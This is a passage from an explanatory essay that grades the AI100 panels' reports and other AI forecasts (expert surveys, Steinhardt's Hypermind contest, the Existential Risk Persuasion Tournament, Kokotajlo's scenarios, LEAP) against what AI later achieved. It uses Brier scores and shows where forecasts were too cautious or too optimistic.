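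Caution after earlier hype explains the 2021 report better. AI has a long history of raising expectations and then losing funding when it disappoints, and self-driving cars were a recent example. The 2021 panel also complained that the media often exaggerated AI's potential in both directions, so it had reason to sound restrained. In 2016, the same caution seems to have made the panel careful about online courses and home robots, which had already disappointed people. Self-driving cars had not yet done so, and the panel was less careful about them. But language models had plenty of real faults in 2021, so the panel might have doubted them even without the disappointment over cars.

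There are also good reasons to distrust benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems. The 2021 panel was wary of them, partly because language models had exploited their flaws. It was right to discount the scores, but discounting scores should not mean ignoring how they change. Suppose a model can get 30% of a test's questions right through accidental clues and needs real ability for the other 70%. A model with half the necessary ability will score 65%, and one with 80% of it will score 86%. Both scores overstate ability, but the increase still reflects a real improvement.

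The 2021 panel put too little faith in a test score, but the 2016 panel had put too much, taking good results in computer vision as a sign that software was nearly ready to drive. Evaluation remained a problem in 2026, when Stanford HAI wrote that AI's technical progress was outpacing many of the frameworks for evaluating it.

Commitment to older methods is harder to test. Researchers who have spent their careers designing components by hand may be slow to accept that a general method has made those components unnecessary. The 2021 panel's expectation that hand-built parts would return fits this explanation, but the field's history would have led to the same conclusion, since general and hand-coded methods had alternated. Rahwan's explanation suggests a milder version, that people whose job is to have new ideas tend to overestimate how many are needed.

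The panel's distance from company laboratories may have mattered too. Only three of the 17 members in 2021 listed a company (LinkedIn, Google or Sony AI) among their affiliations. Most of the others worked at universities, which could not afford to train the largest models and see the results for themselves. The panel did have some connection to the laboratories, as Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar on the panel, was also advising OpenAI on policy.

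Being closer to industry would not have helped the 2016 panel. Two weeks before its report came out, Ford promised to have fully driverless cars carrying passengers in 2021. Companies have better information about their own technology, but they also have products to sell and investors to impress. Their optimism about cars in 2016 turned out to be wrong, although they were right in 2021 to be more optimistic than most academics about language models.

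The evidence best supports a combination of three explanations: panellists believed that progress needed new ideas, they discounted test scores, and they remembered recent disappointments. The need for consensus then made their conclusions vaguer. Nobody can separate these causes properly without knowing what each panellist thought. A future panel could ask its members for private probabilities before they start writing, much as Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* does every month with a standing group of experts. The committee could then check whether panellists from industry, or those who work on neural networks, gave different answers.

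### Were the panels trying to forecast?

The panels' defenders can reply that nobody asked the panels for forecasts. AI100 describes its mission as "to assess AI", and an assessment of AI's current state can be excellent even if the next five years bring something unexpected.

This is a fair objection to grading the reports purely as forecasts, but the panels were also expected to look ahead. AI100 says that each panel "envisions the potential advances that lie ahead", and the 2021 report was meant to help companies allocate resources and governments plan. Officials will plan differently if they read that language models have a fundamental weakness than if they read that the weakness may disappear in two years.

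Judging the panels in hindsight calls for more caution. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas, with four possible outcomes. He told some readers which outcome had supposedly occurred. They rated that outcome as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known it.

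To readers in 2026, GPT-3 looks like an obvious sign of what was coming, but in 2021 it was one of several impressive systems, and many earlier methods had worked well for a while and then stalled. A careful forecaster might reasonably have given the actual course of events a 25% chance. If scaling had stopped working in 2022, people would now be quoting the sentence about deep learning's dominance as an example of the panel's good judgement. The panel's mistake may have been smaller than it looks, but nobody can show that because the panel gave no probabilities.

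### What does the 2026 panel expect?

The 2026 panel forecasts that automated laboratories will become the norm within a decade and that manual trades will stay out of AI's reach. idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), a German press release, adds that other fields where people think they are immune to AI will probably change fundamentally soon. The panel did not set any tests for its forecasts, so those in the table are suggestions.

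| Expectation | It held up if | It failed if |
|---|---|---|
| Automated laboratories become the norm within a decade | In 2036, over half of a random sample of chemistry and biology laboratories run most experiments without people handling the samples | Fewer than a quarter do |
| Manual trades stay out of reach | In 2031, nobody sells robotic plumbing or wiring repairs in ordinary homes without a person on site or operating the robot remotely | Companies sell such repairs in at least ten cities |
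| Fields that think they are immune change fundamentally soon | By 2031, AI has cut employment or prices by a quarter in at least two of five fields chosen now | It has done so in none |
| Powerful AI might cause real-world harm through cyberattacks | By 2031, an official inquiry blames an AI system acting without an attacker's instructions for deaths or $1 billion of damage | Nothing could show this, because of "might" |

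In an automated laboratory, software proposes an experiment, robotic equipment mixes and heats the materials, instruments measure the result, and the software uses the measurement to choose the next experiment. Machines can repeat this loop overnight, and they record failed experiments as thoroughly as successful ones. According to the science chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, AI began moving from single steps towards whole scientific workflows in 2025, including designing experiments. But the best agents scored below 20% at replicating the work in whole research papers.

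A laboratory can also run without people and still fail to make reliable discoveries. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists examined the data and argued that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. A survey in 2031 would give an early indication of whether the panel's forecast is on course. If only 5% of laboratories met the test by then, the share would have to grow more than tenfold in the next five years for the forecast to come true.

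The forecast about manual trades leans the opposite way from the 2016 panel's mistake, and Moravec's observation supports it. A plumber, for example, has to reach behind a badly installed boiler and judge by feel whether a joint will hold. Since robots still fail at most household tasks, the forecast will probably still be correct in 2031. A check in 2036 would be more informative. "Out of reach" should refer only to the physical work, because electricians may well use AI to diagnose faults and write quotations.

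This forecast is in some tension with the warning to fields that think they are immune, because plumbers are among the people most likely to think so. The panel presumably had office professions in mind, but it named none in its takeaway. A survey in 2027 could establish which professions believe AI cannot do their work, before anyone knows which of them are right.

"Fundamental" also needs a measurable definition. The press release compares AI's effects with technology's effects on journalism, music and retail over the past 30 years. The Pew Research Center found that US newspapers employed 57% fewer newsroom staff in 2020 than in 2008. A 25% change within five years would be about as fast. Judges would still have to decide how much of any fall was due to AI, which economists find hard even with detailed payroll records.

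Rahwan thinks people may be underestimating how much AI will change human culture. In the interview with hpd, he says that AI is already influencing how people speak. He, Hiromu Yakura and others found that after ChatGPT's release, words it favours, such as "delve", became more common in academic talks on YouTube. Linguists can measure this again in 2031 and 2036, but vocabulary is only a small part of culture, and the fashion for a word may fade quickly.

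The 2026 panel expects that the next five years will "surprise us just as much" if the current pace continues. One way to measure surprise is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave to an event that then happened. An event given a 50% chance has a surprise of 1, and one given a 5% chance has a surprise of 4.3. The 2026 panellists could give probabilities for fifty possible developments now, and their successors could calculate the average surprise in 2031. But they could not compare it with the previous five years, because the 2021 panel gave no probabilities.

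## Did forecasters who gave numbers do better?

Like the 2021 panel, most people who made numerical forecasts about AI between 2016 and 2026 expected it to improve at language and mathematics, but much more slowly than it did. The 2026 panel is therefore largely right that few people predicted where AI would be today. Some forecasters came close, and because the rest gave dates and probabilities, anyone can check how wrong they were and on which subjects.

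### How to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared error of a forecast, so lower is better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it does not happen, their scores are 0.01 and 0.36, so the forecaster who said 10% does better.

A single question is therefore poor evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose each of these two people repeats their forecast on 100 similar questions. The one who always says 60% will have the better average score only if more than 35 of the events happen.

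Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance, forecasting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while rounding down to zero gives a worse one of 0.30.

### What AI researchers expected

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts on when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was a 50% chance of this by some time between 2040 and 2050.

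Katja Grace, who has led four surveys of AI researchers, set a harder test. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports her first survey, from 2016, which asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A different team asked nearly the same question in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the later results.

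| Year of survey | Even odds by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date barely moved for six years, although GPT-3 and the scaling curves appeared in that time. A small group who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved it later, from 2062 to 2076, though that change could be due to chance. The date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Researchers seem to have changed their minds when everybody else did, rather than when the technical evidence first appeared.

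The dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 Grace's team asked some people to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of reaching this level, and asked others for the chance that machines would reach it by certain years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away, a bigger difference than the whole shift since 2022. When the team asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

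Turning the answers into one date also takes judgement. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then decide how to combine the curves. But Grace's team used almost the same questions and methods each time, so the change in dates between surveys is better evidence than any single date.

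The low response rate is a more familiar worry. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, explains that the invitations did not mention risk, that the team paid people to respond, and that only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of very advanced AI. People with that interest may still have been more likely to reply, but there were probably too few of them to change the results much.

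The surveys also asked about particular tasks, and those forecasts are easier to check. Like the AI100 panels, the researchers surveyed in 2016 overestimated progress in manual tasks and underestimated it in mathematics. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots still cannot. They expected an AI to win the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, by about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper.

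They had not corrected this by the end of 2024. That December, Grace's fourth survey asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a check of AI forecasts by a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven, on the equations that describe flowing liquids, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. Another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November, when Lean's community certified the proof that Alpöge had found with Claude.

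### Steinhardt's contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on the website Hypermind. Contestants predicted the best score any AI would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from high school to postgraduate level.

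When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and at least one person had told Steinhardt's group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. The contestants' combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. The actual score was 50.3%, about what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%.

The contestants predicted faster progress than Steinhardt did, and Steinhardt thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted even slower progress. The contestants also overestimated progress on one of the four benchmarks, which measured how well image recognition copes with pictures altered to fool it.

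The contestants gave a range of possible scores as well as a central guess, and the MATH result was far outside that range. One of them, commenting on Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting one year in*, pointed out that Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. The contestant thought that without this limit the MMLU result might not have been a surprise, but that 50.3% on MATH very probably still would have been.

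How accurate the forecast looked depended heavily on the date. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on many scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It wrote out its steps, tried each problem many times and gave its most common answer. Google published it in the last two days before the deadline. A week earlier, the best published score was still 6.9%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. Benchmark scores often stay flat for months and then jump, which is a good reason to distrust a narrow forecast range for a particular day.

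Steinhardt entered the next round. *AI forecasting two years in*, a review of the 2023 results, ranked his forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting website, as the best. Both already knew about the surprise of 2022 when they made their forecasts.

Metaculus has not always done so well on AI. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, reviewed an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found that the crowd had narrowly beaten chance, even though the tournament offered prize money. Most of those forecasts came due before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The crowd's forecasts for two years ahead were not clearly worse than those for less than a year ahead, and its biggest misses followed no obvious pattern.

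### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of named forecasters ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about dangers to humanity over the coming century, along with shorter-term questions whose answers would soon be known. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on world politics. The participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade each other.

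By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI later achieved. The table adds Brier scores, treating each result as a yes-or-no question.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' score | Superforecasters' score |
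|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | | | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Somebody who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than either group.

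The Olympiad question is the most striking because a gold medal had been a famous target for years. The superforecasters' median date for AI winning one was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Language models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. A year later, several AI systems got every problem right, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

The superforecasters' usual method may have worked poorly here. They tend to start from how often similar things have happened and then adjust, which works well for elections and wars. But AI had never won an Olympiad medal, and forecasters who assume big changes are rare will repeatedly be wrong in a field where they have become common.

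Judging the forecasters on these four questions alone would be unfair. AI did better than expected on all four, so the table favours anyone who was optimistic about AI, whatever their reasons. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The people with the best short-term records disagreed about the long-term risks, so their accuracy is not enough to decide which of them to believe about the next hundred years.

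### What 2026 Looks Like

In August 2021, a month before the second AI100 report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, on the forum LessWrong. It started from GPT-3 and described what might happen in each of the next five years if companies kept scaling up their models.

| What Kokotajlo described | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022: companies tune large models to be chatbots, which are fun to talk to but erratic | ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and fitted this well |
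| 2023: wild hype, and models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | The hype came. OpenAI's chief executive put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million |
| 2024: the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | Very close to Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra |
| 2024: the hype begins to fade | It grew |
| 2025: AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero came close in 2022, three years early |
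| 2026: the age of the AI assistant begins | Agents that do office work and programming are in wide use |
| By 2026: AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into ideological territories | Propagandists use AI, but nothing on this scale has happened |

Kokotajlo's forecast described the next five years much better than the 2021 report did, though he had no information that the panel lacked. The main difference was that he started from the scaling curves and asked what the world would look like if they continued, while the panel asked what was wrong with existing systems.

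Kokotajlo's predictions were most accurate about what companies would build and least accurate about how society would react, which scaling curves do not help predict.

*What 2026 Looks Like* gives dates and some quantities, but it is one detailed story with few probabilities, so it is not strictly a numerical forecast and nobody can give it a Brier score. A reader in 2021 could not have told whether Kokotajlo thought this future had a 5% or a 50% chance of being roughly right.

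### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A forecasting panel can learn from its mistakes if the same people answer repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, to run for three years from summer 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, people from the technology industry, superforecasters and members of the public.

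In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave no more than 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). AI did so about 14 years before the deadline, so an 81% forecast now scores 0.04 and a 30% forecast scores 0.49. Even the better score can overstate a forecaster's accuracy, because someone who was 81% sure about 2040 may have thought 2026 almost impossible.

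For example, Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again higher than most, and AI reached 53% a year early. Todd also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by December 2027.

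In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast a measure from the evaluation group METR. METR times human experts on software tasks, then works out how long a task can be before an AI's success rate drops below 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports both figures. More than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected over eight months happened in less than three weeks.

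In the same wave, the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date they gave was 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

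The panel's forecasts have moved closer to what has happened, but slowly. In the first wave, 38% of the experts thought AI would most likely rank as a technology of the century, like electricity, by 2040. Nine months later, 53% of the same people thought so. The share of superforecasters who thought so started lower and rose more.

### When forecasters expected too much

Forecasters have overestimated AI progress as well as underestimated it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks eleven well-known public predictions, had graded five of them by September 2026. Of those five, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic's Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code.

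Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. The first AI100 panel wrote that same year that fully automated radiology was unlikely within fifteen years. The panel's more cautious forecast proved more accurate.

Todd is kinder to company leaders and thinks that what they promised in six months has typically taken six to eighteen. The two verdicts are closer than they seem, because if each forecast is marked right or wrong on its date, an event that comes a few months late counts the same as one that never comes. Todd also agrees with most forecasters that AI has had no large effect on national output or employment so far, so people who expected an economic upheaval by now were wrong.

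One group of forecasters was about right. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was close on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how prominent AI would become as a public issue. It must have helped that these people followed AI closely enough to answer a long survey about it for fun, and that they had to look only a year ahead.

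### Skill or luck?

People remember Kokotajlo's scenario because it turned out to be fairly accurate. Hundreds of other people also published views on AI's future in 2021, most of which are now forgotten. Suppose 200 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the next five years by tossing a coin. On average, about two of them will get at least nine right. Those two will look skilled in hindsight, and they will probably be able to offer a theory of why they were right.

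A few accurate forecasts therefore do not prove that anyone could have known the future in 2021. Ruling out luck would require picking the forecaster first and checking the results afterwards. Kokotajlo has since had something like this test, as the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

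This makes pure luck less likely, but the two successes are not independent. Both scenarios predicted rapid progress through more compute, and someone who always predicts that will seem skilled until progress slows. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that, in the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI soon did about as well on that year's questions as people who thought it was far off, so a good record over one year did not show which group would eventually be right.

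### What a wrong number is good for

Numbers can give a false impression of precision. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, the median was 750,000 times lower, or about 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites this result and criticises a more recent one. Experts on the panel had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress in 2030. Their average answer was 23%, which *Introducing LEAP* misreported as the chance they gave to "rapid" progress by 2030. The institute corrected its report.

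But critics could find that mistake only because they had a number and a question to compare it with. People probably disagree just as much about what "likely" or "for the foreseeable future" means in an AI100 report, but nobody can measure that disagreement.

Forecasters can also learn what to fix from a wrong number. Todd found that the forecasts that were too low had two causes, doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last and a habit of expecting test scores to rise by the same number of points each year. When progress is steady in percentage terms, a system that has gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to go later from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected for both, and the later forecasts were better. The 2021 panel's phrase "may be coming to an end" is too vague to correct in this way.

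Grace makes a more practical argument for asking researchers to make forecasts. A government deciding whether to regulate AI or speed it up already relies on a guess about the future, even if nobody has written it down. The middle of the forecast range is often the least useful part for that decision. The researchers who gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 also gave it a 10% chance by 2027. An official who read only the later date could reasonably have left the problem to a successor, but few governments would ignore a 10% chance of such a large upheaval within four years.
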